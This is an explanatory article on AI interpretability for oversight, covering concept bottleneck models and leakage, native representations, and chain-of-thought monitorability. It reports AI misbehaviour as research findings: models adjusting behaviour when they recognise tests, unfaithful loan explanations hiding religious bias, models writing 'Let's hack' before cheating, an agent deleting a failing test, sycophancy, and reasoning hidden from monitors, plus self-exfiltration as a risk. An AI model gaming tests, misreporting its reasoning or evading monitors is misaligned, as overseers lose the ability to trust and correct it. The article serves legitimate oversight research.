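# Should an AI explain itself in human concepts or its own? Tradeoffs for oversight

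## What does it mean for an AI to explain itself in human concepts or in its own?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. These explanations can help people decide whether to put an AI system into service and whether to keep it there, since the outputs alone often don't provide enough information. Researchers have two broad approaches. They can build the system so that it reasons through human concepts, which are distinctions people already have and can name, such as "wing colour" or "deception". Or they can let the system develop its own way of computing during training, and study the distinctions it formed.

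The person who decides is doing what the literature calls oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight as one or more people monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides the oversight of advanced AI into auditing models before release, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises the same findings, lists four places an overseer can look: the system's external actions, the messages it exchanges with other AI systems, the text it writes while working on a task, and its internal activations.

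An overseer can start by watching what a system does, since some harmful acts are incriminating by themselves, but Taylor describes this as a minimum that is not enough alone. Models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it seems. An overseer who wants to know why a system behaved well has to look at its reasoning, either as text or as activations.

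### Activations and native representations

A neural network turns input into output through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one piece of input, which in a language model is a token (a word or a fragment of one). We can write the activation as *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*ₘ), where *m* is often in the thousands and nobody assigns a meaning to any of the entries.

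*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) formally defines what it means for such a list to represent something. Let *Z* be the set of all activations that can occur at a given point in the network. A property is any subset *P* of *Z*, and an activation has the property if it is in *P*. If *Z* has *N* members, it has 2^*N* subsets, nearly all of which are arbitrary and play no part in how the network works. An internal structure counts as a representation only if it varies systematically with some regularity across a defined class of contexts and plays a reproducible part in the model's computation. A native representation is one that the model formed in training and uses in its computation, whether or not people have a name for it.

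Such representations arise without labels because training favours whatever improves the model's predictions. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict text one byte at a time. They gave it no sentiment labels, yet a single unit came to track sentiment and directly influenced the text the network generated. Tracking sentiment helps prediction because whether a review is happy or angry affects which words come next.

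*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, shows the mechanism in finer detail. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens as a sequence of integers and cannot see the page, so it must keep track of the character count to predict line breaks well. For example, if a line may hold 50 characters and already holds 42, the word "tin" still fits but "aluminum" does not. The researchers found ten features (recurring patterns in the activations) that respond to overlapping ranges of the count, one to about 35 to 55 characters and another to about 45 to 65. Together the features trace a curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions of the activation. When the researchers overwrote those dimensions with values typical of a different count, the model changed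 where it broke the line. When they erased the count, predictions became much worse only where a line break was due.

Anyone can understand a quantity like "characters so far in this line," but Gurnee and colleagues made little progress while they tested for quantities they chose themselves. In hindsight, those quantities differed from the ones the model represents cleanly. The researchers got further once they started from the model's features.

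### Constraining a model and translating it

Discussions of this subject often confuse two choices. When developers build a model, they choose whether it must compute through human concepts. If it doesn't have to, researchers later choose whether to translate its computations into human terms. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same distinction between models that are interpretable by design and explanations that researchers add to a finished model.

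The two approaches are easy to confuse because both can produce an explanation in English. In a model constrained to use human concepts, the words are part of the mechanism, so changing them may change the answer. A translation only describes the mechanism, so it can be wrong without affecting how the model works.

| Design | Must the model compute through human terms? | Does anyone translate afterwards? |
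|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Yes, at one layer | No need |
| Readable chain of thought | In part: long reasoning passes through text | No need |
| Search for native representations | No | Only if researchers add labels |
| Translation of activations into words | No | Yes |

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named human concepts that a model's prediction must pass through. For example, a loan model with this layer would first score each applicant on income, existing debt and missed payments, then decide from those scores.

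A chain of thought is the text a language model writes for itself while working towards an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls this text a unique opportunity for safety because a monitor can read it for signs of an intent to misbehave. A monitor is a person or model that reads another model's reasoning, actions or activations to spot misbehaviour. Chain of thought falls between explaining in human concepts and explaining in the model's own. The text is informative because the model needs it as working space on hard tasks, but the model computes every word in activations that aren't constrained by human vocabulary.

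The remaining designs do not change the model. Researchers can search for native representations by looking for structure in the activations and working out what it does, as with the character count. They may or may not then label it in plain language. Translation tries to produce a plain-language description from the start. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The description scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Anthropic has used the method to audit models before release, but warns that the descriptions can be wrong.

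Nothing prevents a developer from using several of these on one system. A model that writes out its reasoning also has activations to study.

### Legible, faithful and monitorable

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is legible if a human or automated reader can understand it, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws a related distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. It gives the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation shows the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give.

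A legible explanation can be unfaithful, as an experiment with loan applications shows. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. A separate model proposed attributes that might affect the decisions and wrote two versions of each application, meant to differ in only one attribute. In one pair, the finances were identical and a single sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, approved one application and rejected the other. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when rejecting the application, but reasoned that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when approving the other version. It did not cite religion as a factor in either case.

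One flipped pair could be chance, so the evidence is the average across the whole set. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The paired versions may still have differed in ways the researchers did not intend, although a filter for such flaws removed 42% of the candidate attributes. The rejection would be legible to the applicant who received it but unfaithful, because it would leave out something that affected the decision.

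Now suppose the bank went to the other extreme and handed over the model itself, with every number it computed on the application. The information would be accurate and complete, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. The Court of Justice of the European Union has considered a similar case, in which a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the judgment, reports that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The customer must be able to understand which personal data the firm used, and how. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is the same comparison as in the paired loan applications.

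American credit rules give more weight to faithfulness. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The lender must disclose a reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness, but it need not explain how or why the factor counted against them.

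Legibility is fairly easy to test by asking a reader. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade legibility from 0 to 4, and a chain of thought can score 4 even if it is confused or uninformative about the final answer. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. Text in a language the user cannot read scores badly for legibility but may still have perfect coverage.

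Faithfulness is harder to measure. Measuring it directly would mean reading the model's internal computation as a line of reasoning and comparing the explanation with it, and nobody can yet read the computation well enough. Researchers instead use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results of these tests can vary across tasks and models. At a minimum, it must be possible for an explanation to fail the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work on methods whose explanations stayed the same after experimenters randomised the model's weights, which showed that the explanations were not describing the model.

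This difficulty is one reason some safety researchers have turned to monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from the evidence available to it. This standard is more practical because a chain of thought need not match the computation at every step, as long as it reliably contains the part that would reveal misbehaviour. Monitorability also depends on who is reading and what they are looking for. The loan texts would help an examiner check whether the model had considered debt at all, but would mislead one looking for religious bias.

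### Overseeing a system that outperforms its overseer

A competent loan officer can check a loan decision by redoing it from the file. Overseers lose this kind of check as AI systems take on work the overseers could not do themselves, and attempts to replace it are called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as how to use limited amounts of human oversight effectively in training AI models, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as how to supervise systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

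The proposed methods try to help a weaker judge oversee more capable systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions giving the less capable overseer more computing resources and having several highly capable systems debate one another, but cautions that these methods might not scale to superhuman systems. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

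An overseer who cannot redo an AI system's work needs some other evidence of how the system did it, which an explanation can provide. If the system's reasoning comes in steps she understands, she can check them one at a time, provided they are the steps the system really took. Much present-day oversight has a more modest aim. Taylor and colleagues, for example, aim to detect undesired behaviour or properties, which is less demanding than making oversight robust enough to train superhuman systems.

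### The dilemma

A major advantage of human concepts is that people can check them. An examiner can compare a score for "income" with a payslip, and an applicant can dispute it. But a list of human concepts may leave out something the model uses, as the loan texts left out religion. An examiner might at least think to look for religion, because it has a name. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) picture human and machine concepts as two sets that only partly overlap, and they expect that even the concepts that seem shared would differ on inspection. If they are right, a monitor that looks only for "deception" or "harmful intent" may miss something important that has no human name.

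Native representations are complete in that whatever the model used must be somewhere in its computation, but having all of it is not the same as understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues point out that researchers already have the exact calculation a network performs and do not consider this enough to understand it. Similarly, biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* without coming to understand the worm. Pierucci and colleagues add that researchers might locate a representation, measure when it is active and alter it with predictable effects, and still be unable to say what distinction it encodes.

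The harm this does depends on how much of what matters for safety lies outside the concepts people share with the model. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so most concepts should be shared. But most methods start from human labels, so they will find the shared concepts first, and their successes are little evidence of how much they miss. Taylor reports that the experts disagreed about the extent and impact of non-human concepts.

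## How does a concept bottleneck force a model to use human concepts, and what does it cost?

With a concept bottleneck, developers choose the concepts in advance instead of finding out later which ones a model shares with people. In 2009, before modern deep learning, researchers were building systems that recognised faces and animals from lists of attributes, but networks that predicted the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its current form by showing how to convert an ordinary neural network into a concept bottleneck model.

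### From input to concepts to label

One of the two test cases is grading osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. Radiologists grade its severity partly by looking for bone spurs and narrowing of the space between the bones. A standard network maps the image directly to a grade, while a concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first part, *g*, takes the image *x* and outputs a list of concept scores, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), with one number for each of *k* named concepts. The second part, *f*, takes only those scores and outputs the grade, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). Since *f* never receives the image, the image can affect the grade only through *ĉ*.

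To convert an existing network, developers resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept and add a training penalty whenever a unit's score differs from the value a person recorded for that concept. People therefore have to label concepts in the training images, but not in new ones.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, *g* learns to predict concepts from images while *f* learns to predict grades from the concept values that people recorded, so *f* receives *g*'s imperfect scores only once the model is in use. In sequential training, developers train *g* first and then train *f* on *g*'s scores, which lets *f* adapt to *g*'s mistakes. In joint training, they train both parts at once to minimise the label error plus λ times the concept error. A smaller λ gives the concepts less weight, and as λ approaches zero, the model becomes a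 standard network whose middle layer has no particular meaning.

The knee dataset contained 36,369 X-rays, each graded from 0 to 3 and labelled with ten clinical concepts. The bird dataset contained 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Model | Knee X-rays: root mean square error in the grade | Birds: share of species wrong |
|---|---|---|
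| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, probably because radiologists use these concepts to assign the grade. On birds, it reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Joint training did best on birds because it can adjust the concepts to suit the task.

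These results are from 2020 and used small image networks, and how the researchers prepared the data affects how to interpret them. They started with 18 clinical concepts for the knee but dropped eight, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. That left too few examples to learn from, and keeping the rare concepts made the grades less accurate. The bird attributes came from crowdworkers who often disagreed, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, the researchers gave every crow that label. This made a bird's concept labels a kind of code for its species, so the task was easier than it would be with labels that described the individual bird.

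The bottleneck models also coped better with changed backgrounds, which ordinary accuracy tests don't measure. The researchers pasted each bird species onto one type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network's error rate in identifying species was 62.7%, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. An attribute like "black wings" appears in many species and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background a poor shortcut for predicting it.

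### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist sees that the model has scored "bone spur" highly because of a flaw in the image, she can overwrite the score, and *f* recalculates the grade without retraining. She can also test an explanation by setting the joint space score to normal and checking whether the model still predicts severe arthritis. This shows what the model's prediction depends on, but not what causes the patient's arthritis. For example, swelling may help predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score would then improve the prediction, but it wouldn't show that reducing the swelling would treat the arthritis.

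Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded values. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on the birds, but a large improvement required correcting several groups of attributes. Both results assume an expert who never misjudges a concept.

This kind of control is harder to get from a network that developers did not constrain. Simple classifiers trained to read the bird attributes from the standard network's activations were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. Even with an accurate reading, the researchers would not have known how to change one concept without changing the others.

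The training method affected how well corrections worked. Independent training gave the most accurate grades once all ten knee concepts had their true values, since *f* had learned from true values, but slightly less accurate grades when nobody intervened. Giving the true concepts to a joint model with a very small λ made its grades slightly less accurate, because its concept scores had drifted away from what their names meant and *f* had learned to rely on the drifted scores.

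### Leakage

Leakage is information that passes through a concept bottleneck although the concept names do not account for it. Suppose bird species A and B both have a wing bar, a pale stripe across the wing. The model outputs 0.7 for "wing bar" on species A and 0.9 on species B, perhaps because B's stripe is brighter or because B tends to sit in darker trees. Both scores are above 0.5, so the explanation reads "wing bar: yes" each time. But the label predictor can still name both species correctly by answering A when the score is below 0.8 and B when it is above, and the stated concept cannot explain how it distinguishes them.

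If the score is rounded to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it, both birds score 1, the predictor computes 0.2 for each, and it answers B every time. The model loses some accuracy because it had been using differences in the score, not the presence of a wing bar, to tell the species apart. This leakage can also spoil corrections. If an expert confirms that a bird of species A has a wing bar and sets the score to 1, the model changes its correct answer to a wrong one.

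Joint training encourages this leakage, because separating the two scores reduces the label error. Sequential training gives *g* no such incentive, but *f* can still exploit any differences in *g*'s scores. Under independent training, *f* learns only from recorded concept values, so it never learns that 0.7 and 0.9 mean different species. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) describe independent training as the usual choice for limiting leakage, although it may need concept labels for both parts. They state the underlying requirement as conditional independence, meaning that once we know the concepts *c*, the input *x* should add no information about the label *y*. If the list of concepts omits something relevant to the label, the model will either lose that information or leak it through the concept scores.

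Long concept lists make leakage easier. Suppose the concept layer takes an activation *a* with *n* entries and computes *ĉ* = *Wa* for *K* concepts. If *K* is at least *n*, even a random matrix *W* is almost always reversible. A linear label predictor can then recover *a* from *ĉ* and classify as well as it could without the bottleneck, whatever the concepts are called. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which random words worked as well as sensible concepts once the list was about half as long as the activation.

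De Santis and colleagues also found severe leakage in a model that used very few concepts per decision. An existing method for classifying birds used a language model to propose concepts for each species, then labelled each concept only on pictures of that species. When they replaced the concepts with random words, the model still came close to the accuracy of an unconstrained network while using one or two "concepts" per prediction. A concept labelled only on pictures of one species is almost another name for that species. When they instead labelled every concept across all the images, accuracy dropped substantially for both random words and real concepts.

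### Repairs and what they give up

Some repairs reduce leakage by narrowing the bottleneck. The simplest is to use hard concepts, which can only be "yes" or "no". Knab and colleagues, drawing on *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), report that graded scores leak more readily than discrete ones. But hard concepts are more difficult to train and cannot express degrees, such as a joint space being somewhat narrow. They can also still leak, because a long series of yes-or-no answers can encode extra information. Koh and colleagues found a milder version of this tradeoff when they gave the label predictor probabilities instead of raw scores. Corrections worked better, but the error on birds rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

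Other repairs widen the bottleneck to recover accuracy. A side channel lets the label predictor use some unlabelled information *z* alongside the concepts, so that *y* = *f*(*c*, *z*). This helps when the list of concepts is incomplete, but it makes an expert's corrections less reliable, because *z* may also encode the concept the expert changed.

Concept embeddings keep the named concepts but give each one a vector, or list of numbers. As *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) describes, the model computes two vectors for each concept, *c*⁺ for when the concept is present and *c*⁻ for when it is absent. If it estimates the probability of presence as *p*, it passes on the mixture *pc*⁺ + (1 − *p*)*c*⁻. An expert who knows that the concept is present can substitute *c*⁺. These models are more accurate than plain bottlenecks, but a vector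 can carry much more information than its label conveys. Hill and colleagues show that the vector for "contains vegetables" can also encode onions and carrots, which nobody had labelled. They extract these finer concepts and add them to the model. For an overseer, though, the label "contains vegetables" describes only part of what the model passed on. Substituting *c*⁺ doesn't remove the rest, because the model computes *c*⁺ from the same image.

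Another approach is to find a better list of concepts. Language models can propose them, which removes most of the labelling work, but their suggestions may not suit the data. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found proposals such as "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) has a language model revise its proposals repeatedly, and reports beating unconstrained models in certain settings. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) drops the list. A multimodal language model writes a caption for each image, and the classifier sees only the caption. Visual information can reach the classifier only through this text, so the paper calls the method leakage-free by construction. However, the model that writes the caption is unconstrained, and its choice of words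 could carry information that a reader would overlook.

De Santis and his colleagues take the concepts from the model itself. They first train a standard image classifier. They then get candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of the classifier's activations as a combination of a few learned features. GPT-4.1 names each feature by looking at images that strongly activate it, then marks the concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images. Because the name may not be right, the researchers use these marks to train a new concept layer. They then train a label predictor that uses only a few concepts at a time.

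To compare methods fairly, they measure how many concepts it takes to account for 95% of a decision. A concept's contribution is the size of its score multiplied by its weight. With an average of five concepts per decision, the accuracies were:

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet (everyday images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Concepts taken from the model | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
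| Best earlier bottleneck tested, with concepts from a language model | 69.1% | 64.6% | 62.2% |

The accuracy gap to the standard network is between 3 and 7 points. Allowing more concepts narrows it, but some of the recovered accuracy is leakage. In bird classification, the concepts do no better than random words once each decision uses ten or more. Even under tight limits on the number of concepts, random words do much better than chance. The method also leaves the step from image to concept as opaque as before. In one case the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" in a skin lesion and diagnosed the wrong cancer. Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis, but the concept layer doesn't explain why the model detected the nests.

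Developers can take some concepts from the model and add others by hand. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes a 2026 method that discards the sparse autoencoder features that are hard to interpret or steer with, then adds units for concepts the user specifies.

### Concept bottlenecks in language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes bottlenecks for sorting text into categories and for writing text. For sorting, ChatGPT proposed between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset, and a program rated how closely each text matched each concept. On four standard datasets of reviews, news and encyclopedia entries, the bottleneck models scored between 90.1% and 98.3%, which was 0.9 to 5.0 points below a fine-tuned standard model. Correcting the concept ratings brought them to within 0.6 points of the standard model on two datasets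 and slightly above it on the other two.

The correction step is somewhat suspect because it sets a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT proposed that concept for a category other than the text's true one. A business concept therefore always scores zero on a sports story in the training data, even if the story is about a club's finances. This resembles the labelling that let random words work as concepts in the bird task. The concept layer may be learning the categories more or less directly, so the near-perfect match with the standard model is weak evidence that human concepts are enough for the task. The scores before correction give a more cautious estimate of how much performance the bottleneck loses.

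Sun and colleagues also switched off the concept "overpriced" in a model that classified restaurant and shop reviews, and its classification of 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews complained about price. For the other 21%, either the language model missed the complaint or the "overpriced" unit was also responding to something else.

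Writing text is harder because no list of concepts covers everything that goes into choosing the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore placed an unsupervised layer, whose units have no assigned meaning, beside the concept layer in Meta's open model Llama 3 8B. The model uses both layers to choose each token. The concepts were only the categories of each dataset, which for the news data were world, sport, business and technology. Grammar, facts, names and the line of argument had to come through the unsupervised layer.

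The model may therefore ignore its concept units. To prevent this, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict the concepts from the unsupervised layer, and trained that layer to keep the classifier's predictions no better than chance. They tested the model by setting one concept unit to a high value and checking whether the generated text matched that concept.

| Measure | Movie reviews | Yelp reviews | News | Encyclopedia entries |
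|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text matches the chosen concept | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| The same, without the extra training | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Perplexity, bottleneck model | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity, standard model | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the generated text, so lower usually means more fluent. Sun and colleagues regard the two models as similarly fluent, because broken text can reach a perplexity of about 500. Still, the bottleneck model did worse on three of the four datasets, and its perplexity on Yelp reviews was almost double the other model's. The extra training is also limited because its small classifier was linear, so the unsupervised layer might keep information about the concepts in a form that the classifier cannot detect.

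Both layers were added to a finished model. Developers can instead include concepts when they first train a language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a language model with more than 100,000 concepts, and a goal of reaching millions. With so many concepts, something important is less likely to lack a name. But the list of concepts is also far longer than a typical activation, and a bottleneck longer than the activation can stop constraining anything. Its value to an overseer will depend on whether each prediction uses only a few of the concepts.

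Using concepts in pretraining does not have to reduce performance. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) reports better average results than its baselines on GPT-2 and Pythia models, which are small by current standards. However, its concepts are codes the model learned, not distinctions that people named in advance. The gain suggests that predicting in larger units can help a model, but it doesn't show what happens when people choose the units. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* calls the expected loss in performance an alignment tax, and notes that researchers have tested most designs of this kind only at small or moderate scale.

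### The accuracy gap, and why agents are different

The size of the accuracy gap depends on how complete the concept labels are, how many concepts the model uses, and how complex its label predictor is. Knab and colleagues note that early models with complete, detailed concept labels could match or beat standard networks, as on the knee X-rays. Without such labels, accuracy falls when the list leaves out something the task needs, as *Concept frustration* (2026) also notes. Developers can recover the loss with more concepts or a more complex label predictor, but this makes the explanation harder to follow. Many papers report accuracy without accounting for the number of concepts, which favours long lists and hides this tradeoff. The gap of 3 to 7 points that De Santis and colleagues found with five concepts per decision is therefore a better estimate for image classification than the many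 claims of parity.

Almost all of this evidence comes from classification. More than 80% of the papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed use only images, and in most the model picks a single label. Exceptions include bottlenecks for choosing actions in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. But Knab and colleagues treat it as an open question whether models that generate text or images can offer the same guarantees as classifiers.

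An AI agent fixing a failing test in a large software project might base its next step on an error message from an hour ago, the name of a function and a guess about what the user wants. Nobody could list all the necessary concepts in advance, so the agent would need something like Sun's unsupervised layer, and most of its work would pass through that layer. A plan to delete the test instead of fixing the fault could pass through it too. Training the layer to carry no information about "deception" would help only if "deception" was on the list of concepts and the training data contained good examples of it.

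Such examples may be scarce. Koh and colleagues had to drop cysts from their list of concepts because too few X-rays showed them, and serious misconduct by an AI agent is also likely to be rare in the data that developers can label. So a bottleneck could be worst at learning the concepts an overseer most needs.

Corrections may also work less well for overseeing agents. A radiologist can look at the X-ray and decide whether there is a bone spur, often more easily than she can determine the grade. But an overseer watching an agent do work beyond her own ability might see a score of 0.2 for "this change is safe" and have no independent way to tell whether it should be higher.

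## Why can a model's written reasoning be read, and how much does reading it catch?

Ordinary language has words for most of the concepts an agent will need, and language models already write in it. A chain of thought therefore works as a loose bottleneck that doesn't require labeled concepts. Whether an overseer can rely on it depends on how much of the model's computation has to pass through the text and whether people can understand that text.

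### Why long computations pass through text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of network that writes one token at a time. To choose a token, a transformer runs its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use results only from the layers below it, at the current position in the text and at earlier ones. A calculation done without writing can therefore have only as many successive steps as the layers allow. Once the model writes a token, it becomes part of the input, and the bottom layer can use it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that this is the only way for information to get from higher layers back to lower ones.

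If a transformer has three layers and each can do one step of a sum, it can do only three steps before it has to write down the running total. To finish a seven-step sum in which each step needs the result of the one before, it has to write after the third step and again after the sixth. Layers in real models do more than this, so the limit is harder to state for them. Researchers use the term "opaque serial depth" for the longest computation a model can do without passing through readable text.

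This shows that a long serial computation must leave something in the text, but not that anyone can understand it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* bases its case for readability on training. Models first learn to predict human writing, which leaves them with a strong tendency to use words as people do. The paper combines the two claims into an "externalized reasoning property": on hard enough tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand it. The need for working memory comes from the architecture, but further training could change how readable the reasoning of current models is.

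Training also gives some reason to expect the text to be candid. When an ordinary chatbot is asked to think step by step, its reasoning is part of its answer, and developers have trained it to give answers that look helpful and harmless. Developers train reasoning models to write at length before answering, but typically reward them for the final result. Nothing directly penalises these models for writing down a bad plan, so the text may reveal intentions that the answer would omit. Researchers have found models writing "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before doing so.

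### When writing is necessary and when it is a habit

A model may write out its reasoning because it cannot do the task without doing so, or only because it tends to. These two reasons support different safety claims.

If a harmful act takes long planning that the model cannot do silently, the plan has to appear in the text. If a capable monitor finds no plan there, that is some evidence that none exists. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes this situation as likely for many of the most severe risks, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer without being noticed. Even in these cases, the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

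If a model writes out its reasoning from habit rather than need, a monitor can still catch it writing down bad intentions. But innocent-looking text is weak evidence of safety, because the model could have done the relevant reasoning in its activations. A habit is also easier to lose than a need, for example if developers penalise long reasoning during training. Some harmful acts also take little reasoning, which will matter more as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

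Researchers can test how much a model relies on its written reasoning by changing the text. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct chains of thought from Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. If the model was relying on the text, the error should have carried through to the answer.

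| Test | Model's normal accuracy | Planted errors that carried through |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The planted errors were changes to numbers and operations on the mathematics test but false statements on the other tests, so this comparison alone could mislead. But when Jia and Mu changed numbers in a harder arithmetic task, 64.5% of the errors carried through. The pattern was weaker in a small reasoning model, which followed fewer of the planted errors overall.

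In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in much larger models. They cut off DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at different points and tried to predict its final answer, either with a monitor that read the text or with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. On questions that mostly required recall, the probe could predict the answer long before the text indicated one. In effect, the model kept writing out deliberation after its answer was settled. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the monitor improved at nearly the same rate. The difference between their rates was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap was smaller on the harder questions but still present.

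The necessity argument therefore covers a set of tasks that shrinks as models improve. Within the DeepSeek family, larger models' answers were generally easier to predict early on. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) also found that leading models can do some useful computation without leaving a readable trace. This computation improved accuracy on synthetic tasks by up to 13 percentage points.

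### Scoring a monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) provides the broadest measurement of how much a reader catches, with 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In intervention evaluations, researchers change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint to a question, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In process evaluations, the model solves a problem with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems, and the monitor has to identify which solution it used. In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor has to predict something about the output that researchers can check directly, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

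The score, called g-mean², is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 runs in which a model cheated and clears 95 of 100 in which it did not, it scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores about 0.25.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. OpenAI describes most leading reasoning models as fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. But monitorability was very low in a test of sycophancy (changing a judgement to please the user), perhaps because agreeing with someone takes little reasoning.

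Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. OpenAI also tried to get more text by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. This helped, but less so when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it.

Stronger monitors did better. More time to think also improved a monitor's score faster when it could read the chain of thought than when it could see only actions. A weaker overseer might therefore make up for some of the difference in ability by giving the monitor more time to think.

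### Training and the monitorability tax

Reinforcement learning could make reasoning harder to read, since it rewards results regardless of how the model reached them. OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its large training runs and found an increase in the early steps and no material decline overall. But these were only two runs, and they came before some models showed a decline in monitorability in 2026.

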